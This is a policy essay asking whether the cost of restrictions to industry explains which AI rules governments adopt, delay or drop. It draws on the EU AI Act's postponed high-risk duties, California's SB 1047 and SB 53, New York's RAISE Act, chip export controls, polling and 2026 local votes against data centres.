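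The chip controls show that the US government will restrict a product at the centre of the AI industry when it sees a threat to national security, but not that it will restrict its own frontier developers. An American company can use as many of the same chips as it can afford, and may benefit if its Chinese competitors fall behind. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping foreign companies from getting around existing export restrictions, and doesn't mention making models safer.

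The November rule also formally removed a control on the models themselves, while BIS tightened its limits on chips. In January 2025, BIS had restricted exports of the weights (the trained parameters) of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the wider regulation that contained this control. The control covered the models that developers had spent the most to create, but it would not have stopped an American company from training a model or selling access to it at home.

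### What developers remain free to do

An American or European developer that can get the chips needs no official approval to train a model of any size or to release it. Those are the two points at which a frontier model would be easiest to stop.

EU rules for the most capable AI models are strong enough to disprove, for some severe risks, the claim that regulation omits the riskiest uses. A provider whose model could give serious help with making a biological weapon must reduce that risk or face fines and a possible recall. It is less clear whether the Commission would recall a popular model that thousands of European companies depended on. A recall would hurt those companies as well as the developer, and the Commission would be under intense pressure to accept a promise of better safeguards instead.

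In California, the limits on a model depend on the framework its company writes. If the framework rules out releasing a model with a certain dangerous ability, that limit is legally binding for as long as the company keeps the framework. A company with a vague framework has little more than a duty to publish it. The same law could therefore set different limits for two equally dangerous models, with the stricter limits falling on the company that wrote the more cautious framework.

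The claim that the law omits serious risks is strongest for concentration of power. Experts rated this risk almost as severe as dangerous capabilities, but none of these laws limits how much computing power, revenue or influence a single developer may acquire. The chip controls might add to the problem by weakening foreign competitors. Any binding limit would have to come from other laws, such as competition law.

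## What happens to AI rules that would be expensive?

In July 2026 the European Union banned nudification and postponed its rules on high-risk systems in a single law, Regulation 2026/1744. High-risk systems are those used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit, or in regulated products, such as medical devices. *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (Cooley, 2025) gives the original start dates as August 2026 for the listed areas and August 2027 for products. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The nudification ban began to apply just over four months after the EU published the law.

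Sources differ on when the EU adopted this law. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, but the Parliament announced its final vote on 16 June, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining. The Council, which represents national governments, followed on 29 June. The Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, dates the regulation 8 July.

The EU law looks like strong evidence that regulation concentrates on uses that are cheap to restrict. It bans a trade that earns little and gives banks, employers and manufacturers more time to comply. But the two groups of uses may not be equally risky, and the rules for the second group were only delayed, not repealed. The EU also delayed them at least partly for a reason other than cost.

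### The missing standards

Technical standards turn a general duty, such as managing risk, into steps that a company can follow. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a system built to the official standards complies with the law. Without those standards, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires, and regulators may disagree.

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, two months after the duties for listed uses would have started, and the rest are unfinished.

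The official reason for the delay is therefore true but incomplete, and cost is part of it. The European Union wrote in the regulation that the original date could not be justified, because standards and national authorities were late and this risked significantly raising implementation costs.

But missing standards can't fully explain why the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models either, yet the EU didn't postpone the duties on those models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the amending law did not change the August 2026 enforcement powers. In place of standards, the Commission pointed companies to its Code of Practice. It could have tried a similar stopgap for high-risk systems, although one code for a few model developers is easier to write than guidance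 for everything from exam grading to medical scanners.

Some campaigners blame companies for the late standards. In *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by the 5Rights Foundation, civil society groups wrote that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards it was citing as a reason to delay the Act. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, writes that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the standards committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

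That count shows who had influence over the standards, but not that anyone stalled them. Companies also have a reason to want standards finished, because following one is the safest way to comply. A Dutch regulator told Euronews that standards normally take many years, so the EU's original two-year deadline may have been unrealistic. Industry influence may matter more for what the standards require than for when they are finished. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, researchers Yeung and Shaw argue that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests. They want the Commission itself to oversee politically contested rules of this kind.

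The postponement will also exempt some systems even after the new start date. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before that date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 will be exempt in this way, but under the old dates it would have had to comply from launch. AI products change often, so many of these exemptions may be short, but companies now have a reason to avoid changes that would end them.

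### What companies asked for

In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the European Commission for a two-year pause. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that they wanted the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and that the Commission declined a general grace period at that stage. Consumer and privacy groups replied that there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, according to Euronews (2025). In November, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems only.

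*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compared the proposal with lobbying papers and found close matches on several points, including the delay. The groups also report that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Those figures cover lobbying on all digital law, including privacy and competition, so they don't show how much companies spent on the AI Act.

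A match between companies' requests and the proposal doesn't prove that lobbying caused it either. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked for a delay because standards were missing, which was true, so the Commission might have reached the same conclusion on its own. Comparing requests with the final law is more informative because it includes the requests that were rejected. The table also includes a request from ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, which business groups sent to lawmakers in March 2026.

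| What companies asked for | Who asked | What the final law did |
|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after the standards are published | DIGITALEUROPE | Set fixed dates, whether or not the standards are ready |
| Pause the AI Act's implementation and enforcement | Meta | Left the duties and enforcement dates for general-purpose models unchanged |
| Abolish the registration of AI systems | DIGITALEUROPE | Kept registration for systems that providers classify as not high-risk, but with less information |
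| Move products with their own safety laws out of the main high-risk rules | ERT and other business groups | Moved machinery, but not medical devices |
| Let companies use sensitive personal data to correct bias in any AI system | Google | Allowed it where strictly necessary, with safeguards |

Companies got at least part of four of their five requests. The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council restored it in a simpler form. Machinery makers will still face safety rules, because the Commission must write matching requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.

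The request the EU did not grant, a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, would have helped the largest AI developers most. If the EU mainly spared the activities that earn AI companies the most, we would expect it to have granted that request first.

Political opposition explains this better than revenue does. High-risk duties fall on many European businesses, including banks, hospitals and factories, and their complaints reach ministers in every member state. The heaviest duties on general-purpose models fall on a few companies, most of them American. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports one affected industry's relief. In their statement, the business groups emphasized small firms and quoted a Commission estimate of up to €319,000 in initial costs for a small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system. That figure is near the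 top of the range CEPS gave for a company with no quality management system, so it describes an expensive case rather than a typical one.

Timing may also have mattered. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and most of the relevant providers had already signed the Code of Practice. A pause in 2026 would not have recovered the money they had already spent on complying, whereas most companies with high-risk systems could still avoid or defer the expense.

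### California's second attempt

SB 1047 was the most demanding frontier bill to reach a governor's desk in the United States. It covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. An analysis by the California State Assembly says developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut a model down before training it. They would also have had to assess its risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the state attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

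The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 in August 2024. Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic member of Congress from San Francisco, warned that it could harm innovation (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). Many technology companies, including OpenAI, opposed it (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

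Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it didn't take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting, so large models would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He did mention the harm to innovation, and noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In the 30 days before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" from AI.

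A year later Newsom signed SB 53, although his objection to regulating only the largest models applies at least as well to that law. The two bills differed mainly in what developers had to do. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what lawmakers dropped from the earlier bill: the shutdown requirement, all duties before training, yearly independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines tied to the cost of computing.

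Those fines could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, the fine could have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

Cost was only part of the reason for the omissions. Critics of SB 1047 called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, since a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Newsom had also asked for rules based on evidence, and the expert group he then convened recommended transparency and whistleblower protections. On cost, IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* quotes the lawyer Lily Li, who recalled concerns that the audits would be too strict and the penalties too onerous.

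SB 53 originally required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement shortly before the final vote, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. This left the state dependent on insiders to reveal that a company had broken its own safety promises. Cost would be an odd reason for the removal, because auditors' fees are tiny next to the revenue of the companies covered. Companies may have worried more about what auditors would find, or how they would use confidential information, than about the fees.

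### New York and Colorado

New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest provision after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on such releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

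| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Reasonable safeguards | Published framework and risk report | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Published framework and risk report |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

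New York kept some provisions that California had dropped or never had. One of them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), lets regulators write further rules. Regulators could use this power to make the law stricter over time without another vote, or they might not use it.

The ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" came closest of any provision in these bills to limiting the most dangerous models. It could also have cost a developer far more than any fine, because it might have blocked a product worth billions. Its removal fits the claim that regulation concentrates on uses that are cheap to restrict better than the reduction in fines does. A supporter of the amendments could answer that "unreasonable risk" was too vague to enforce, and that a shared standard in two large states is better than a stricter one in New York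 alone.

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, targeted uses of AI rather than frontier models. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. These duties were due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed them to the end of June 2026. In 2026, before they took effect, legislators replaced the act with a narrower law that relies more on disclosure.

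Much the same happened to the EU's high-risk rules, which cover many of the same decisions, except that the EU has so far kept the substance. In both places, a wide range of ordinary businesses faced new paperwork, and lawmakers made concessions before the rules took effect. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a general retreat by states from broad bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors judged them too onerous for the industry.

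These cases are all well known because people fought over them, so they aren't a fair sample. Most bills fail or are weakened, including those that would cost little. Only a small share of the chatbot bills that states considered in 2026 became law. A proper test of whether cost makes a difference would follow cheap and costly proposals from their first drafts and compare how much of each was cut. Nobody appears to have done this for AI.

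### Washington and the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. States that kept such laws could lose money for broadband and other programmes. The order singled out Colorado's act for criticism.

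This is an attempt at pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. An executive order can't do that on its own, so the administration needs either a court victory or an act of Congress. In a national policy framework published later, the administration urged Congress to override state laws that conflict with its approach.

The order's test measures a law's burden, not the risk the law addresses. A challenge based on it would therefore remove expensive rules first, even those that address severe risks, and leave cheap ones in place. If the courts or Congress adopted that test, they would create much the same bias as a conservation agency that abolished the parks on its most valuable land first.

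The White House said, however, that it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. These exceptions would probably spare many of the chatbot laws and the laws on sexual deepfakes, while leaving laws on frontier models and on bias more exposed. Some of the spared laws, such as Connecticut's limits on companion chatbots for minors, are expensive. Child protection is popular with voters in both parties, which may matter more here than what the rules cost.

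The threat had achieved little by June 2026. The Associated Press found no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. States introduced more AI bills than the year before, and Republicans sponsored some of them. Congress had stalled, and leading members of both parties harshly criticized a bipartisan House draft. The order may still have discouraged some legislators from proposing strict bills, which a count of bills would not show.

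### Military uses

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. But if a police force uses a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use.

The EU AI Act excludes military and national security systems, some of which could be extremely dangerous. This supports the claim that regulation omits some of the riskiest uses, at least in this law. It is weaker evidence that cost decides which uses get regulated. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble gives this as a reason for the exclusion, along with the role of international law in governing war. Member states would also have been regulating themselves. Limiting military AI would mean losing military advantage, which revenue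 barely reflects.

In the United States, Anthropic tried to set such limits by agreement, asking for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

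No AI law required either of the limits that Anthropic wanted. The company was willing to lose business over them, but its customer, the government, found them too burdensome to accept. Companies usually argue that a limit on AI is too expensive, and governments decide whether to believe them. Here the government was objecting to limits that a company wanted, and it had much more power to get its way than a company usually does.

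### When a park turns out to be valuable

Conservation researchers have studied what happens to protected land when someone wants to use it. Governments can allow more activities in a park, shrink it or abolish it. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner et al., 2019) counted 3,749 such legal changes in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and weakened the rules in another 1.66 million. The researchers linked 62% of the changes to industrial-scale extraction and development, such as mining, oil and large infrastructure.

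Governments therefore weakened the rules over more than three times as much area as they removed from protection. The history of AI rules so far looks similar. The EU postponed and trimmed its high-risk duties but did not repeal them, and New York kept a frontier AI law but dropped its bar on release. Counting only repeals would miss most of these changes.

The comparison is limited because the park study covers protections already in force, while most of the AI rules were weakened or dropped as drafts or before their start dates. A closer match is Australia, which announced marine reserves, then suspended the new plans for them in 2013 and redrew them before the fishing bans began. The 62% figure also describes only changes that happened. It doesn't give the chance that a park will lose protection once someone finds oil there, because the study left out parks that faced the same pressure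 and kept their protection. A similar estimate for AI would also have to count the rules that survived.

### Expensive rules that survived

The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models on schedule on 2 August 2026, even though chief executives had asked for a pause and American developers had their government's support. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address, including biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

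Companies may have had more success influencing the details of the rules. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports claims by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that large technology companies had structural advantages in the drafting of the Code of Practice and pressed the Commission to weaken it. Such lobbying is hard to measure because a law can keep its start date and fines while the guidance on how to comply becomes easier to satisfy.

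Transparency duties also started in August 2026. Companies must tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, label deepfakes, and put machine-readable marks on AI-made content. The EU gave the makers of existing generators four extra months to add the marks, until 2 December 2026. These duties cover some of the most popular AI products, but a label costs much less than a safety test or a lost sale.

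An Illinois bill brought back the independent audits that California had dropped. It passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties, about six months after Trump's order. American chip controls have also survived. The government broadened them in November 2026, although it has relaxed them for some chips.

Even the high-risk rules may prove costly if they take effect on their new dates. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and wrote that Brussels had only gained time. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported complaints from industry that deregulation was too slow and from digital rights groups that it went too far. Before December 2027, companies will have another chance to ask for a delay, and they can still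 cite missing standards unless CEN and CENELEC finish the rest.

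## Could something other than cost explain where AI rules fall?

The rules that lawmakers delayed or dropped were mostly expensive, but several were also vague, hard to enforce or aimed at harm that hadn't happened yet. A rival explanation is only useful here if its predictions differ from those based on cost. Almost every explanation predicts a ban on nudification, because the images have obvious victims, earn little and are easy to describe in a statute. A profitable product with obvious victims, for example, would be more informative because the explanations predict different outcomes.

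### Visible harm

Laws are easier to pass when everyone can see who harmed whom. A faked nude, for example, has a victim and a culprit. But if hiring software turns down slightly more older applicants than it should, few of them find out, so they don't organise. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study of AI policy in American states, note that diffuse harms like this rarely produce organised groups.

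If visible harm matters more than cost, lawmakers should restrict profitable products that have identifiable victims and leave alone cheap-to-restrict uses that have none. Companion chatbots fit the first half of that prediction. Twelve states regulated these popular products after reports of self-harm, though mostly with disclosure and safety duties. The second half fits less well, because the EU banned emotion recognition at work and the use of biometric data to deduce people's religion, mainly in response to arguments about rights.

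Visible harm explains one detail of the frontier laws better than cost does. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require companies to report an incident only after it has caused harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's trained parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Reporting the theft immediately would be embarrassing for a company but would cost it little, and it would give the authorities time to act.

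Disasters have often led to regulation, and IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026) mentions the sinking of the Titanic as an example. But governments sometimes act without one. In *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024) argue that distrust turns a new technology into a political issue. Genetically modified crops became a political issue in Europe before there was any known case of harm to human health. Politicians took up AI in 2016 after a harmless event, a Google program's victory over a champion at the board game Go.

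Guitton and colleagues studied only five technologies, too few to show how much distrust matters compared with cost. One of their cases also complicates the cost explanation, because it suggests that an industry may want a rule that looks expensive. In the 1920s the American aviation industry lobbied for federal safety rules because, without them, the public was reluctant to fly and financiers were reluctant to invest.

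### Laws that already exist

Lawmakers may write little about AI in finance or health care because older laws already apply there. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes American regulators extending their existing powers to AI without waiting for Congress.

This explanation predicts that banks and hospitals face strict limits on AI when you count all the laws that apply to them, and that new AI laws concentrate on activities without an established regulator. Developing frontier models is one such activity, and the EU and three American states have written laws for it. But existing law doesn't explain why the American duties are so light.

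The EU's choices also only partly fit the idea that AI rules avoid industries that are already heavily regulated. The EU moved machinery out of the main high-risk rules and into machinery law, which fits. But it kept medical devices in the high-risk rules and listed credit scoring as high-risk, even though device makers and banks already face heavy regulation.

A researcher would have to score old and new law together for each use of AI to settle the question, and nobody appears to have done this. The scores should also record who can enforce each rule. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty that an agency owes to its superiors from a right that an affected person can invoke. A sector with many duties of this kind could look well protected even if a person wrongly rejected by an AI system had no way to challenge the decision.

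### Constitutions and treaties

Some activities are cheap to restrict but legally protected. Political lies, for example, earn the people who tell them little money directly, so rules against them should be strict if cost explains where AI rules fall, but light if constitutional protection does.

The evidence mostly supports the constitutional explanation. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put false information among the five most severe AI risks, yet European law mainly requires labels on deepfakes and precautions by large platforms. Texas is stricter, but only in the 30 days before an election. Guitton and colleagues describe an early consensus in the United States and the EU that governments could not effectively regulate online disinformation without limiting individual rights.

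That consensus weakened after 2017, when Russian bots targeted Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign and other senior politicians also became targets. In 2018, France passed a law that gives judges 48 hours to rule on complaints. The right to free speech was much the same before and after, but politicians had become willing to go closer to its limits. It may have mattered that some of the victims were politicians.

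The EU's treaties are a weaker explanation for the lack of limits on military AI. They help explain why the EU left military systems out of its AI Act, but not why the American government, which they don't bind, also refused limits. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 74% of Americans wanted their country to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Their government opposed such a ban and was developing these weapons.

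### Abilities that are hard to measure

Officials can enforce a limit only if they can tell when someone has crossed it. Anyone can recognise a nude image, but specialists must run careful tests to find out whether a model could help build a biological weapon. If officials act before they have good evidence, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to harm. The International AI Safety Report calls this an evidence dilemma, according to Gaikwad and colleagues.

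Many frontier laws therefore use training compute as a proxy for danger. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) warns that compute thresholds can miss harmful systems that need little computing power, such as misinformation bots.

If measurement is the main obstacle, governments should be willing to restrict even valuable things when they are easy to measure. American chip controls fit this prediction, because a chip's processing performance is easy to calculate. Limits on models should also tighten as tests improve. If cost is the main obstacle instead, those limits should stay light, or loosen, as models earn more.

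Illinois passed its frontier law three months after Anthropic published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, but the law doesn't limit the release of models that are as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. This slightly favours the cost explanation, though three months is a short time for a legislature, and a company's test is less useful to officials than one they can repeat themselves. New York's decision to drop its ban on unreasonably risky releases fits both explanations, because the ban was vague and potentially expensive.

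### What voters want

If lawmakers simply followed public opinion, popular rules would become law regardless of cost. Two surveys covered American adults' views on specific proposals. In the Maryland survey, 1,202 people answered in the summer of 2025, after reading arguments for and against each proposal. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports answers from 1,690 people in June 2026.

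| Proposal | Support | Likely cost to companies | American law so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety-test results for the most powerful systems | 89% (Verasight) | Low | California requires a summary of risk assessments; New York and Illinois will follow |
| Independent review of those systems before deployment | 89% (Verasight) | High if it delays a release | Illinois will require audits of compliance, but no review before release |
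| Federal power to block a risky system | 80% (Verasight) | High | No equivalent power in the three state frontier laws |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% (Program for Public Consultation) | Low | Texas bans deceptive videos close to an election |
| Government test before AI makes decisions about jobs, loans or health care | 79% (Program for Public Consultation) | High | Colorado replaced a less demanding law before it took effect |

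The most useful comparison is between the first two rows, which concern the same systems. About nine in ten people supported each proposal, more than half of them strongly, but only the cheaper one has become law in anything like the form that people supported. Cost can explain that difference better than public opinion, which was similar for both. Difficulty may also play a part, because carrying out an independent review is harder than publishing a document.

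People may support a rule without letting it decide their vote. Boudreau (2026) found that only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, compared with 60% for inflation and the cost of living, in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, a report for the polling project Navigator Research. A politician could safely ignore most of the people in the table unless they cared enough to change their vote. That may be starting to happen, as the share naming AI as a priority had risen from 7% nine months earlier, and 71% of people in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI.

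Lawmakers have also done little about some of people's biggest worries. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reports an Associated Press poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to protect workers. Yet few of the federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied mention inequality or unemployment.

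Voters don't always want the strictest option, however. *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The EU's approach to frontier models is close to that preference. The same voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, so public opinion doesn't explain why the United States has no federal standard.

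### Cheap rules first

A legislature might reasonably start with cheap rules against real harms. AEI's *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed and Not for the Better* defends "minimally viable regulation", which means starting with a few simple, essential rules and adjusting them as results come in.

On this argument, cost does affect which rules pass, but that isn't a fault. Suppose one rule costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of harm, while another costs $1 billion and prevents $3 billion. The cheap rule prevents $10 of harm per dollar and the expensive one only $3, so it makes sense to pass the cheap one first. But the expensive rule has a net benefit of $2 billion, compared with $9 million for the cheap one, and the case for it is no weaker once the cheap rule has passed.

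If lawmakers are following a sensible sequence, the expensive rules should come once the evidence supports them. If they are avoiding cost, those rules should keep getting delayed or weakened. Both have happened so far. Illinois brought back the audits that California had dropped, and the United States extended its chip controls. But the EU postponed its high-risk rules, and Colorado replaced its law before it took effect.

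*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, found that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising. That suggests lawmakers consider the economy when they decide whether to regulate AI, but it doesn't show whether they were being prudent or giving in to industry.

### Harm now or catastrophe later

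People who rank the risks of AI differently could disagree about whether the rules are biased, even if they agree on the cost and strictness of every rule.

Lawmakers might give priority to harm that is already happening. Women and children have found fake nudes of themselves online, and the Dutch authorities drove families into debt. Researchers can count these victims and check whether a law has helped. Forecasts of catastrophe rest on judgment, and a law based on a mistaken forecast would deprive people of useful products without protecting anyone.

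The other might prioritize preventing the worst outcomes. Even a 1% chance of a million deaths amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, and a government that waits for victims before it acts may not get a second chance. But that figure depends on the 1% estimate. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far to trust rough estimates of events that have never happened.

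The definition of risk can reverse the result of a test for bias. If risk means current harm, nudification is high-risk and the ban on it looks well placed, while frontier models may be low-risk, which would make light rules appropriate. If risk means the chance of catastrophe, the same laws ban a lower-risk use that earns little and let companies release the most dangerous and profitable models without permission, which looks like a strong placement bias.

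Some gaps look bad even if one's main concern is current harm. Someone with that concern has as much reason as anyone to object to the delay of the EU's high-risk rules, because people already suffer from the kind of unfair decisions those rules are meant to prevent.

Others reject the choice. Carvão (2024) wants regulation to deal with current problems and also create incentives for research on containing catastrophic risks. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that every serious incident may have milder forerunners, so responding quickly to fast-growing types of minor incident could make catastrophe less likely. That would help with dangers that build up gradually, but not with those that arrive without warning.

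Many members of the public share both worries. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

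### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local restrictions that would be expensive for the AI industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of voters across all the measures rejected data centre development.

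Ohio had 21 of the measures. According to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while five other towns, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres outright. Some of the questions in Illinois were only advisory.

These measures passed even though they were expensive for industry, which counts against the idea that governments restrict only what is cheap for industry. But most of the people who voted for them won't pay most of the cost. Residents of Piqua can use the same chatbots whether the computers are in Piqua or in Texas. They give up some jobs and property tax revenue, but they avoid the noise and the pressure on local water and electricity supplies. In Boudreau's national figures, the most common concerns about data centres were energy use and utility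 bills (44%) and water (38%).

The votes are therefore weak evidence of whether people would accept costs to themselves to make AI models safer. The towns that voted also weren't a fair sample. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so measures were most likely to appear where opponents had already organised. But opposition is widespread elsewhere too. Boudreau found that the share of Americans who would oppose a data centre in their own community rose from 32% to 58% between December 2025 and September 2026.

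The bans may have little additional effect, because a company that can't build in one town may build in the next, and some of the towns may have had no data centre planned anyway. Still, if enough towns pass bans, building will become slower and more expensive everywhere.

State and national politicians have been more cautious than local voters about restricting data centres. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found in June 2026 that state bills against data centres were struggling to pass, while towns and councils were winning their fights against them. A state legislature has to consider tax revenue and jobs across the whole state, and companies can lobby a few dozen legislators more easily than thousands of voters. The US House overwhelmingly passed a bill on who pays for the electricity, but it only requires state regulators to consider making data centres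 cover the cost (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026).

However, politicians are moving in the voters' direction. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reviewed state and federal bills and found that the share offering new or larger incentives for data centres fell from 32% to 11% in about a year. States could override the local bans, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that pre-emption is unlikely to rescue anything so unpopular. The November elections may have made pre-emption even riskier for politicians. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis that found the strongest supporters of faster data centre development were the most likely to lose their seats. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in those elections, so some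 of those members may have lost because of their party.

North Carolina's rules for its own AI systems suggest that a government may choose weaker protections when it would bear the burden of stronger ones. Gaikwad and colleagues found that the state tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but specifies that this creates no enforceable right. Officials have published a plan with dates for adding stronger protections, which remain advisory for now. A right to challenge the state's decisions would cost AI companies very little and would mainly create work for the state.

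### What the evidence can separate

The polls and the data centre votes show that neither public support nor cost to industry alone explains where AI rules fall. If lawmakers just followed public support, they would have required independent review before release as readily as published risk assessments. And the Ohio towns would not have banned data centres if cost to industry decided everything.

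A narrower cost explanation is that people avoid restrictions whose costs would fall on them. This fits the data centre votes, North Carolina and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but it is harder to refute, because you could describe almost any decision as having little cost for whoever made it. A fair test would have to specify in advance who decides and what they stand to lose.

Rules on false information are lighter than the cost to the people who produce it would suggest, so the evidence there can distinguish constitutional limits from cost. It can only partly distinguish visible harm from cost. Chatbots with reported victims attracted rules despite their popularity, but those rules were mostly mild, so cost may still have influenced how strict they were.

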